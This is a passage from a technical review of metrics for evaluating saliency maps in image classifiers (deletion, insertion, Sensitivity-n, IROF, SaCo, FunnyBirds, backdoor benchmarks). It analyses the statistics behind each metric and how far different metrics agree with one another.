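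ROAR therefore tests where a dataset contains useful information more than what one model relied on, which is why Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They also note that the new network might learn from the shape or position of the grey areas, which is the leak that Rong and colleagues measured.

### Training on random deletions

Both problems become smaller if the parts deleted from training images are chosen independently of any saliency map. F-Fidelity, a framework from 2024, fine-tunes the original classifier on images with random parts missing. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network, so the result should stay closer to the original than a network trained from scratch. During testing, F-Fidelity removes only a random subset of the pixels that a map marks, which keeps the altered images similar to those used for fine-tuning.

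Hesse and colleagues' in-domain protocol, also from 2024, matches the training and test images even more closely. They train the classifier on images with one patch deleted. They then delete each patch of a test image in turn and compute the rank correlation between the patches' saliency values and the resulting drops in the score. Since the position of the deleted patch doesn't depend on what the image shows, it can't reveal the class.

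However, like single-pixel correlation, the protocol never removes two parts of an image together. This helps it avoid unfamiliar images, but it also means that, unlike deletion and Sensitivity-n, the protocol doesn't test joint effects.

### Eight ways of training the same network

Gomez and Mouchère measured whether changes in training make the metrics' rankings more consistent from image to image. They tried every combination of three changes, which gives eight training settings including ordinary training.

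The first change adds a batch of perturbed images to each training step. For each image in this batch, the program averages the feature maps of the last convolutional layer to get a rough saliency map, then picks one of four alterations at random. It darkens the areas with low values, as in Average Drop; darkens those with high values, as in Average Drop in Deletion; blacks out the highest-valued areas, as in deletion; or blurs everything except those areas, as in insertion.

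The second change adds a batch of adversarial images, which contain tiny pixel changes chosen to make the network's answer worse, and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Gomez and Mouchère hoped this would make the score change more smoothly as the metric removes pixels. When they combined the first two changes, they also added a batch of images with both kinds of alteration.

The third change replaces the usual training loss, −log *p*, with the focal loss:

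$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and γ controls how much extra weight the loss gives to difficult images. With the usual loss, an image with *p* = 0.5 counts about 7 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. With γ = 2, it counts about 160 times as much, so training does little to raise the network's confidence from 0.9 towards 1. Gomez and Mouchère used a version that adjusts γ for each image. This loss could make metrics more informative on images that the network would otherwise classify with extreme confidence.

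They trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets and compared 12 saliency methods, four from each of the three families. The eight metrics were deletion, insertion, Average Drop, Average Drop in Deletion, and both versions of DC and of IC. The table gives the number of images they scored in each dataset, and the networks' accuracy on intact images and on images altered as the metrics alter them.

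| Dataset | Images scored | Ordinary training, intact | Ordinary training, altered | All three changes, intact | All three changes, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 76.6% | 44.1% | 70.0% | 47.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 87.1% | 56.4% | 85.3% | 64.5% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 79.7% | 48.0% | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| CrohnIPI (bowel images) | 105 | 83.9% | 73.3% | 81.9% | 70.6% |
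| Time-lapse embryos | 112 | 63.8% | 40.6% | 61.4% | 44.2% |

With ordinary training, the same alterations lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points on the bird images but only about 11 on the bowel images. We can't tell how much of these drops came from removing evidence and how much from making the images unnatural.

The next table shows the change in alpha compared with ordinary training, averaged over the five datasets and eight metrics. One point is 0.01, so 8.3 points means that alpha rose by 0.083.

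| Training change | All 12 methods | Class-activation | Gradient-based | Perturbation-based | Score-CAM, RISE and SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed batches | +6.1 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +9.0 | +9.3 |
| Adversarial batches | −1.3 | +4.8 | +3.9 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Focal loss | +3.2 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.9 | +4.6 |
| Perturbed batches and focal loss | +6.7 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +11.1 | +11.9 |
| Adversarial batches and focal loss | −0.8 | +7.2 | +4.6 | −1.3 | −3.1 |
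| Perturbed and adversarial batches | +4.8 | +3.8 | +5.2 | +5.2 | +4.4 |
| All three | +8.3 | +6.2 | +5.3 | +6.4 | +9.8 |

Combining all three changes had the largest effect for the full set of methods, but the improvement was modest, at 8.3 points. If alpha rose from 0.30 to 0.383, for example, the expected correlation between the average ranking and the ranking on a new image would rise from about 0.55 to 0.62.

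Perturbed batches contributed most of the gain, which supports the idea that unfamiliar images make rankings inconsistent. Adversarial batches on their own slightly lowered alpha for the full set. They also lowered accuracy on images altered by the metrics in all five datasets, for example from 56.4% to 44.5% on the cars.

The averages hide large differences between metrics. On Stanford Cars, perturbed batches and focal loss together had these effects:

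| Metric | Alpha with ordinary training | Alpha with both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average Drop in Deletion | 0.071 | 0.360 |
| IC, one patch at a time | 0.527 | 0.419 |
| Average Drop | 0.606 | 0.496 |

The metric with very low agreement improved greatly, while two with fairly high agreement got worse. The fall in Average Drop's agreement may not make it a worse metric, because some of that agreement could have come from its bias towards maps that keep much of the image. A network that is less affected by darkened areas might reduce both the bias and the agreement, but Gomez and Mouchère did not test this.

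They also varied the weight of the perturbed batch while training on the cars without focal loss. As the weight increased, alpha rose steadily for deletion and Average Drop in Deletion. For insertion and both versions of IC, a tenth of the full weight produced most of the effect. These three metrics blur images instead of blacking out parts of them, and Gomez and Mouchère suggest that networks adapt to blur more easily because it preserves coarse content. The one-patch version of IC rose in this experiment but fell when they added focal loss, so the effects of the changes aren't simply additive.

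### What 5,000 resamples can prove

Gomez and Mouchère report that every difference between ordinary training and training with perturbed batches and focal loss was statistically significant, but almost any difference would be significant under their test. For each network, they computed alpha on 5,000 bootstrap samples (resampled sets of the same images), then compared the two lists of 5,000 alphas with a *t*-test or a Mann-Whitney test.

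These tests treat the 5,000 values as independent observations, but all of them come from the same 100 to 200 images. Drawing more samples makes the tests more sensitive without adding information about other images.

Suppose the mean alphas of two networks are 0.30 and 0.32, and the bootstrap values for each have a standard deviation of 0.04. That standard deviation is already an estimate of how uncertain each alpha is. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the standard error of the difference is

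$$\sqrt{0.04^2+0.04^2} \approx 0.057$$

and the difference of 0.02 is well within chance. The *t*-test instead divides by the number of bootstrap samples:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04^2+0.04^2}{5000}} = 0.0008$$

The same difference is now 25 standard errors from zero. Even a difference of 0.002 would be significant at the 0.05 level, and with enough samples, any difference would be significant.

Because both networks process the same images, a better test would draw one set of images at a time, compute alpha for both networks on that set, and record the difference. If the middle 95% of the 5,000 differences excluded zero, the change in alpha would be unlikely to come from the choice of images.

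Two networks trained the same way from different random starting points can also produce different alphas, and Gomez and Mouchère describe only one network per setting and dataset. The rise from 0.071 to 0.360 on the cars is probably too large to be due to chance. Changes of one or two points, such as the average effect of adversarial batches, could easily disappear in a second training run.

### Whether the ranking holds for the original network

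A more consistent ranking on a specially trained network is useful only if it also holds for the network that people will use. A developer can ensure this by deploying the specially trained network, but it may be less accurate. With all three changes, accuracy on intact photographs fell by 6.6 points for birds and 1.8 points for cars.

If the original network stays in use, there is little evidence that the retrained network's ranking of methods transfers to it. In Gomez and Mouchère's deletion test of four perturbation-based methods on bird images, training with perturbed batches and focal loss raised RISE's share of first places from about 60% to more than 80%. It is encouraging that RISE stayed the winner, but they don't report whether the average rankings of all 12 methods also stayed the same.

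A network trained on perturbed batches has to classify images using whatever the mask leaves, so it may learn to rely on evidence that the original network ignored. Because the masks come from saliency maps, the network could also learn to recognise a class by the shape of the masked region, as in ROAR. Random deletions would avoid this second problem.

Ordinary training choices can strongly affect how a network responds to replaced pixels. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks, one of which had gone through a more elaborate training procedure with many artificial changes to the images. That network still recognised the right class with confidence when large parts of a photograph were a constant colour, while the other's confidence fell quickly. A network that already tolerates missing areas may need no special training before a test.

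If the average rankings on the original and modified networks agree, a tester has some reason to trust the more consistent version. If they disagree, the result is hard to interpret, because the original network's ranking came from images unfamiliar to it, the problem the new training was meant to fix.

The question of transfer doesn't arise if the network can handle missing input from the start. With a vision transformer, for example, a tester can leave out some patches without filling them in. Blücher and colleagues found that omitting patches affected a transformer's confidence much as diffusion inpainting did, which they consider an argument for inpainting in networks that can't omit patches. But incomplete images are natural for a transformer only to the extent that its training prepared it for them.

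Some language models get this preparation as part of their normal training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct text in which a marker replaced random words or parts of words. They argue that removing words when explaining their model therefore keeps the input within the training distribution "by construction". Training an image classifier in the same way would make the test images familiar to it, but the metric would still have to deal with redundancy, because other parts of an image can replace the evidence that was removed.

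## Metrics designed to separate methods more reliably

Metrics can have other weaknesses even when the altered images look natural. A metric's scores may be unstable because it uses too few random samples, or it may make little use of the saliency map's values. It also usually has no true map to compare with. Researchers have designed metrics to address each of these problems.

### Removing segments instead of pixels

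Sensitivity-n uses only 100 random pixel sets per image, which is very few for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. Gevaert and colleagues therefore proposed Seg-Sensitivity-n, which works as follows:

1. Divide the image into about 100 segments of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Give each segment the average saliency of its pixels.
3. Draw 100 random sets of *n* segments, remove each set in turn and record the drop in the score.
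4. Correlate the drops with the sets' total saliency.

Removing segments works better partly because random sets of scattered pixels all remove nearly the same share of the evidence for a class. Suppose that evidence fills a tenth of the photograph and each set removes half of the image, and so half of the evidence on average. With single pixels, the standard deviation of the share removed is only 0.7 percentage points, so every set does about the same damage, which leaves little variation to correlate. With 100 segments, the standard deviation is 15 points. Some sets then remove most of the evidence while others leave most of it, and a good map should predict which.

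The other reason is that 100 sums can determine at most 100 unknown values. A map with 50,176 values can change in many ways without altering the sums, so very different maps can get the same score. Far fewer such changes are possible when the map has only 100 segment values.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in remote sensing for a metric that correlates saliency with changes in the prediction. Removing a few pixels may not noticeably change the prediction, and the total saliency then hardly differs between pixel sets.

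To test their metric, Gevaert and colleagues computed both versions 100 times on the same 256 images from each dataset. For each image, they divided the squared mean of the 100 scores by their variance:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio was much higher for Seg-Sensitivity-n on the three datasets of large photographs, and somewhat higher on the other five.

The ratio depends on how high the scores are as well as how repeatable they are. A correlation estimated from 100 sets has a standard error of about 0.1 if its true value is 0.1, which gives a ratio of about 1. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.075 and the ratio is 44. A useless map with a true correlation of 0 would have a ratio near 0 even if the metric measured it precisely. The other measure, the share of the total variance that comes from repeating the test, avoids this problem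 and also favoured segments.

Seg-Sensitivity-n needs about 100 runs of the classifier per image, the same as the original. Drawing more pixel sets would also reduce the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

### Deletion by segment

*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) had already used segments in a version of deletion. Its metric, iterative removal of features, ranks the segments by average saliency and replaces them one by one with the dataset's mean colour. Each class score is divided by the score for the intact image, so that every curve starts at 1. The metric is the area over the curve, and higher values are better.

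(Both papers describe a segment's value as an average, but their formulas average absolute values. A program that followed the formulas would treat a segment with strong evidence against the class as important and remove it early.)

Rieger and Hansen tested how confidently they could distinguish a real saliency method from random removal using different metrics. They removed the top 10% of segments, or the same number of pixels, and ran a paired *t*-test. The table gives their results for the Gradient method on 40 images. The last column, calculated from the *t* values, shows how many times as many images each procedure would need to match the first row if its average effect stayed the same.

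| What the tester removes | Replacement | *t* | *p* | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments (IROF) | Mean colour | 5.44 | 0.000004 | 1 |
| Squares, following Samek and colleagues | Not listed | 2.77 | 0.009 | 3.9 |
| Single pixels | Mean colour | 2.10 | 0.043 | 6.7 |
| Single pixels | Black | 1.92 | 0.062 | 8.0 |
| Segments (IROF) | Black | 1.58 | 0.122 | 11.9 |

IROF had both the best and the worst result, depending on the replacement colour. Rieger and Hansen state that all the *p*-values are below 0.05, but the two for black replacement are not. Using segments is therefore not enough to make the test sensitive.

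They also compared six saliency methods on 100 ImageNet photographs with each of five networks. All six beat random removal, and all but LIME beat a Sobel edge detector. On a network that diagnoses skin diseases, the edge detector scored 30.3, ahead of Integrated Gradients (29.2), the Gradient method (25.7), LIME (23.2) and a random map (19.2). If the network relies on the outlines of lesions, IROF can't separate a map of edges from a real explanation.

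IROF runs the network once per segment, or about 100 times per image. Rieger and Hansen estimated that evaluating all their methods with ROAR, which retrains the network, would take 241 days on eight graphics processors. They report mean scores and don't measure whether the methods rank the same way from image to image.

### Comparing groups of pixels

Segments don't help with the problem that deletion uses only the order of a map's values. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), which also uses the sizes of the values. Its steps are:

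1. Sort the pixels by saliency and divide them into *K* groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Add up the saliency $s_i$ in each group, with group 1 the highest.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean colour, record the drop in the class probability, and restore the group.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with more saliency causes at least as large a drop, add the difference in saliency to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
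5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)}$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if the pair is in the right order and −1 if it isn't. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and computing it with ten groups takes only 11 runs of the classifier per image.

In the earlier example with regions a, b and c, removing each region alone lowers the score by 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If each region is one group, the graded map (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the peaked map (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) both score 1 on SaCo, because both put every pair in the right order. SaCo uses the values only to weight the pairs, so they affect its score only when the map gets at least one pair wrong.

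Suppose both maps swap their values for b and c. The graded map then scores (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2)/1.0 = 0.60, and the peaked map scores (0.86 + 0.84 − 0.02)/1.72 = 0.98. The peaked map scores higher because it exaggerates the importance of a, so the swap counts for less. Unlike single-pixel correlation, SaCo therefore doesn't measure whether the values are proportional to the effects.

### Whether SaCo detects random maps better

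Wu and colleagues tested their metric, SaCo, against earlier metrics, using ten methods, three vision transformers and three datasets. On the earlier metrics, random values scored about as well as the real methods and sometimes beat Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT, three methods for explaining transformers. On SaCo, random values had a mean score near zero on every dataset, while most real methods had a positive mean score.

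Their results support the claim for the tests they ran, but those tests made it hard to separate the methods. They removed pixels in steps of 10% until none were left. In their example, a photograph of a linnet, the probability had fallen by more than 0.9 for all three maps once 30% of the pixels were gone, so most of the later steps added the same amount to every method's AOPC. Scattered removal may also have improved the random maps' scores, as it may have in Stassin and colleagues' test. The first step removed about 26 scattered pixels from every 256-pixel patch that the transformer reads.

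Random maps always came last in the main test by Yoshikawa and colleagues, which removed whole patches. The failure that Wu and colleagues found therefore does not occur with all deletion-style metrics.

SaCo separates random maps from real ones only on average. For a map of uniform random values, the groups' totals are almost evenly spaced, so the weight of a pair is proportional to the difference between the two groups' ranks. The total weight of all pairs is then $K(K^2-1)/6$, and the weight of the wrongly ordered pairs is $\tfrac12\sum d^2$, where *d* is the difference between a group's rank by saliency and its rank by drop. Subtracting the wrong pairs twice gives

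$$F = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

which is the Spearman correlation. For two unrelated rankings of ten groups, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{9}$, or about 0.33. A random map would therefore score above 0.456, the best method's mean on ImageNet, on nearly one image in ten.

The number of groups also affects how the methods rank. The table gives some of the mean scores on ImageNet. Transformer-MM combines attention with gradients, and LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation.

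| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |

ATTCAT ranks sixth of the ten methods when SaCo uses five groups, third with ten and second with 20, where it nearly ties with Transformer-MM. LRP and Conservative LRP score close to zero, so SaCo hardly separates them from random values either. Wu and colleagues report average scores but not how well the methods' rankings agree between images.

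### Images with a known decisive region

Other tests make up for the lack of a true saliency map by building an image or a model in which the decisive region is known. The strength of such a test depends on the evidence that the model used that region.

| Test | Decisive region | Reason to believe the model used it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Coverage | An adversarial patch pasted onto a photograph | Adding the patch changes the answer to the class it was designed to produce | Which parts of the patch the model needs |
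| FunnyBirds | The parts of a computer-generated bird | Removing a part changes the score, and an accurate model must use enough parts to identify the species | How the parts act together |
| Planted backdoor | A small trigger that training has linked to a wrong class | The trigger makes the model give that wrong answer | Which features of the trigger the model needs |

Lin, Shafiee and colleagues introduced Impact Coverage in *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (2019). It measures how closely the region a saliency method marks coincides with a patch pasted onto the image to change the classifier's prediction. They pasted patches of five sizes onto 410 ImageNet photographs and kept the images on which a ResNet-50 switched to the intended class. Mean coverage was at most 1.5% for LIME, about 3% for SHAP, about 2% for Expected Gradients and 14 to 20% for GSInquire. Two of the researchers also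 co-wrote the paper cited for GSInquire, so an independent test would be useful.

Methods can get these low scores even when they mark the right place. If a patch covers 10,000 pixels and a method marks 300, all of them inside the patch, its coverage is only 3%. Gevaert and colleagues avoid this by always taking as many top pixels from the map as the patch contains.

Some evidence also suggests that a faithful map need not cover the whole patch. When Lin and colleagues removed the regions that SHAP marked, the network's answer changed on 37 to 44% of the images, even though those regions had a coverage of only about 3%. A small part of the patch may have determined the answer, although removing the regions could also have changed some answers by damaging the image.

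### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) consists of 50,000 training images and 500 test images rendered from 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The rendering program removes a beak by drawing the same bird without it, so no grey patch is left in the image. Half of the training images are missing randomly chosen parts, so the network is trained on incomplete birds as well as complete ones.

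The correctness score is the Spearman correlation between the saliency in each of the five parts and the drop in the class score when only that part is missing. The correlation is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so chance gives 0.5. The completeness score measures whether the explanation highlights the parts needed for the classification without marking irrelevant ones. The table gives both scores for three methods.

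| Method | Completeness, VGG16 | Correctness, VGG16 | Completeness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Completeness, transformer | Correctness, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Integrated Gradients is the most complete of the three methods with every network, but Grad-CAM and RISE have better correctness scores with VGG16 and the transformer. So even when the important parts are known, the best method depends on whether the user wants to find those parts or to rank them. With ResNet-50, all three methods have correctness scores only slightly above chance.

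Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness score is calculated as if the model processed each part separately. As with single-pixel correlation, both the beak and the tail can therefore be rated unimportant when either is enough to identify the species. With only five parts, the score for a single image is also very rough. The correlation for a random map would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

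The averages are fairly stable. For the two methods Hesse and colleagues checked, training each network a second time changed the overall score by at most 0.039, and using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed it by at most 0.009. They did not measure agreement between images. The test can also be slow for some methods, and they estimate that RISE would need about 50 hours on a powerful graphics processor for 2,500 images.

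FunnyBirds can't test a classifier that is already in use, because the network has to be trained on the artificial birds. Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textures made little difference to the results, but they still recommend adding a benchmark with natural images. Failure on these simple birds is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on photographs, where the evidence doesn't come in five separate parts.

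### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden association that someone trains into a network so that a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) trained 36 models with backdoors, using triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, location and size. Only one of the seven saliency methods they tested could uncover the entire trigger region, and that method doesn't need access to the inside of the model. But a network may learn to react to only one corner or one colour of the trigger, and a faithful saliency map would then leave the rest unmarked.

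*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for a benchmark and presents a backdoor test designed to meet them. Yang and colleagues warn that the result can also depend on how the tester processes the maps afterwards and which of the model's outputs the maps explain. Two comparisons of the same methods could therefore disagree even with identical triggers.

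Backdoor tests are a good way to find out whether a method would reveal a planted shortcut. They are less informative about ordinary predictions, because a trigger, like an adversarial patch, is usually compact and enough by itself to produce the prediction.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully designed environment in which the features that count for and against an output are known. Saliency methods disagreed even in this environment. To see whether the findings held for a real network, the paper visually compared maps from a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. A visual comparison can show that a method behaves similarly on photographs, but not that its maps are faithful.

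### Metrics from 2025 and 2026

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the replacement value affects deletion and insertion, using 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. Method rankings were much more stable with insertion than with deletion. The paper still considers insertion unreliable because the altered images are out-of-distribution, and proposes computing a replacement that removes information while keeping the image as close to in-distribution as possible.

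That stability applies across replacement values. In Gevaert and colleagues' study, insertion was much less consistent across images than other metrics. A metric can apparently give similar average rankings with many replacement values and still rank the methods differently from one image to the next.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* proposes metrics that account for the user's question, including whether the map should explain one class or the choice between two, and how specific the class is. These metrics could avoid penalising a map meant for a different question, but they don't by themselves make rankings more consistent.

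The reliability index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures how stable explanations are. In the paper's test with duplicated features, random explanations scored a perfect 1.00 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.93. Random explanations ranked last in a different part of the evaluation, where the causes were known. An uninformative explanation can be perfectly stable, so the index cannot replace a faithfulness metric.

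*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from the explanations and tests how closely it matches the original model on new data. Testing on new data guards against explanations that fit only the examples used to produce them. Like the correlation metrics, this method uses the explanation's values to make predictions that can be wrong.

A non-exhaustive search for metrics from these two years found no published alphas for any of these four proposals. Their results on replacement values, stability or prediction can't show whether the metrics rank saliency methods consistently from image to image.

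### Whether coarse maps explain the higher agreement

Seg-Sensitivity-n's higher alpha on large photographs may not be due only to lower sampling noise, because averaging over segments also removes some of the differences between maps. Suppose a segment has 500 pixels. A grainy map gives 50 of them a value of 1 and the rest 0, while a smooth map gives all 500 a value of 0.1. Both maps average 0.1 over the segment, so the metric treats them as identical there, even if the grainy map highlights the wrong 50 pixels.

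This makes the metric insensitive to fine detail, but doesn't necessarily make it favour coarse maps. When Gevaert and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with DeepSHAP on ImageNet, Grad-CAM did better on most metrics, but DeepSHAP, whose maps are much grainier, clearly did better on IROF. In Rieger and Hansen's skin disease test, Grad-CAM scored 35.2 and the grainier SmoothGrad scored 35.3. Segment-based metrics may give LIME and KernelSHAP a different advantage, because these methods are also fitted by removing segments.

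Impact Coverage is more likely to favour coarse maps because they can fill a compact patch. This may have contributed to its high alphas.

Two checks could separate these explanations. The first is to average many runs of the original Sensitivity-n before ranking the methods, which would remove most of its sampling noise. If its alpha then rose to the level of Seg-Sensitivity-n, noise would account for the difference. The second is to include a map that gives each segment a random value. If that map ranked above real but grainy maps on most images, Seg-Sensitivity-n would be favoring coarse maps, and its high alpha would be no reason to trust its ranking.

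## Whether different metrics measure the same thing

Two metrics can each rank saliency methods consistently across images but in different orders. Suppose one metric ranks three methods ABC, from best to worst, on every image, and another ranks them CBA. Alpha is 1 for both metrics, but a developer would choose A based on the first and C based on the second. At least one metric is wrong if both are meant to measure the same property. Otherwise both can be right, and the developer has to decide which property matters.

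### Correlations on CIFAR-10

For each saliency method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from different metrics across their 10,000 photographs. They computed AOPC after replacing 100 pixels with the dataset mean.

High scores are better for single-pixel correlation and most-relevant-first AOPC, but low scores are better for least-relevant-first AOPC. If least-relevant-first AOPC agrees with either of the other two metrics, its correlation with that metric should therefore be negative.

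| Metrics compared | Sign if they agree | Gradient | Gradient × Input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and most-relevant-first AOPC | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and least-relevant-first AOPC | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Most- and least-relevant-first AOPC | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

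Single-pixel correlation agrees weakly with both versions of AOPC. Tomsett and colleagues seem to interpret the negative values in the second row as further disagreement, but negative values here indicate agreement.

Some of this weakness could come from noise. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of each metric's variance that are not noise, then roughly

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

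AOPC is deterministic here, but single-pixel correlation depends on which 100 pixels the tester chooses. If half of the variance in single-pixel correlation were noise, the observed correlation between the two metrics would be only 0.71 even if they measured exactly the same thing. The Gradient method's observed 0.34 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.48, but DeepSHAP's 0.00 would stay at 0.00 however much noise there was.

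The correlation between the two AOPC orders has the wrong sign for every method. DeepSHAP, for example, tends to score badly in one order on the photographs where it scores well in the other. Its correlation between the two orders is 0.77, the same as between two versions of most-relevant-first AOPC that differ only in the replacement colour. This probably reflects differences between the photographs more than differences between the maps, because some predictions are easier to disturb than others, as with the frogs. Dividing each score by the AOPC of a random order on the same photograph would remove much of this effect.

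### Why the edge detector won in one order

Average scores can show whether two metrics rank the methods differently, which correlations across images can't. When pixels were replaced with the dataset mean, Gradient × Input ranked best if the pixels were replaced from most to least relevant, and worst if they were replaced from least to most relevant. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored poorly in the first order and best in the second.

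Tomsett and colleagues identify two likely causes. The first is that an edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of even colour, such as a clear sky, and painting part of the sky grey removes little that the classifier needs. Deep Taylor decomposition produces similar maps and also did well. The second is that maps with negative values perform poorly on photographs that the network classifies with high confidence.

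The negative values also change what the metric tests. Suppose a map gives three pixels the values 0.6, 0 and −0.4. Least-relevant-first removal starts with the −0.4 pixel, which the map marks as evidence against the class, before the 0 pixel, which it marks as making no difference. In a map without negative values, the lowest-ranked pixels are just the unimportant ones. The same formula therefore tests how well a method finds evidence against the class if its maps have negative values, and how well it finds pixels that don't matter if they don't. Sorting by absolute value would test both kinds of method on finding pixels that don't matter.

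The edge detector's success isn't entirely a fault of the metric, because flat areas may be unimportant to this network. The two orders test opposite ends of each map, and a map that correctly identifies the least important areas can easily be wrong about the most important ones.

### Larger comparisons

Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most of their metrics. Deletion and IROF were an exception, and were most alike on small images, where a segment contains only a few pixels. Opposite removal orders also had strong negative correlations with each other. The researchers conclude that the two orders give largely the same information, so testers can save time by computing only one.

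Whether this is good advice depends on how they handled the signs of the scores, which they don't explain. Their deletion score is the average output that remains after removal, so a good map scores low in most-relevant-first order and high in least-relevant-first order. If they correlated these scores directly, a negative correlation means that the orders agree. If they first reversed some scores so that higher was always better, a negative correlation means that the orders conflict, and computing only one would hide the conflict. The second possibility seems more likely, because an image with a high initial output tends to keep a high output in both orders, which should make the correlation between unreversed scores positive.

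Earlier benchmarks compared several properties of saliency maps and found no method that was best overall. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested seven methods on two datasets with ResNet50 and VGG16. They found that Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most metrics, but no method was best on all of them. Insertion was their only faithfulness metric, so this conclusion mostly concerns differences between faithfulness, localization and stability.

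Even so, small changes to a formula reversed some of Li and colleagues' results. RISE did well when they checked whether the map's highest value fell on the object, but came last when they measured the share of the highlighted area that fell there. In another test, they trained one network to name an object pasted into a scene and a second to name the scene. A good method should mark the object more strongly for the first network. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM came first of five methods when they compared the average saliency on the object, but last when they compared the object's share of each map's total saliency.

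*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) applied several faithfulness metrics to the same maps, which came from eight methods run on a subset of the ImageNet validation photographs. The methods include AdaSISE, a variant of RISE that takes its masks from the network's feature maps, and TAME, which trains an additional attention component to produce the map. The table gives the mean scores for ResNet-50, with ranks in brackets.

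| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 (1) | 0.292 (7) | 0.500 (7) | 96.85% (7) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.071 (2) | 0.199 (3) | 0.603 (5) | 66.26% (5) |
| Occlusion | 0.088 (3) | 0.238 (6) | 0.501 (6) | 94.77% (6) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 (4) | 0.447 (8) | 0.387 (8) | 96.99% (8) |
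| AdaSISE | 0.129 (5) | 0.166 (1) | 0.635 (2) | 47.05% (4) |
| RISE | 0.134 (6) | 0.170 (2) | 0.642 (1) | 14.02% (1) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 (7) | 0.201 (4) | 0.616 (3) | 14.96% (2) |
| TAME | 0.176 (8) | 0.206 (5) | 0.611 (4) | 27.45% (3) |

Integrated Gradients is the best method by deletion but the second worst by the other three metrics. A positive Spearman correlation between two metrics means that they rank the methods similarly. The correlations calculated from these ranks show that deletion differs most from the other metrics.

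| | ROAD | Insertion | Average Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −0.33 | −0.62 | −0.74 |
| ROAD | | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Insertion | | | 0.93 |

With eight methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The correlations of −0.33 and −0.62 therefore show a lack of agreement but don't establish that the metrics rank the methods in opposite orders. Vandersmissen and Oramas report a "lack of coherency" between some of the metrics and find that properties of the maps, such as sparsity, can strongly affect the scores. Average Drop's bias towards maps that keep much of the image is one example.

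More recent comparisons have used more metrics without finding a clear winner. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) cite LATEC, the benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, as evidence that metrics often produce conflicting results. They also compared 14 existing saliency methods and a new one on ten faithfulness metrics, using photographs and retinal scans, with three networks for each type of image.

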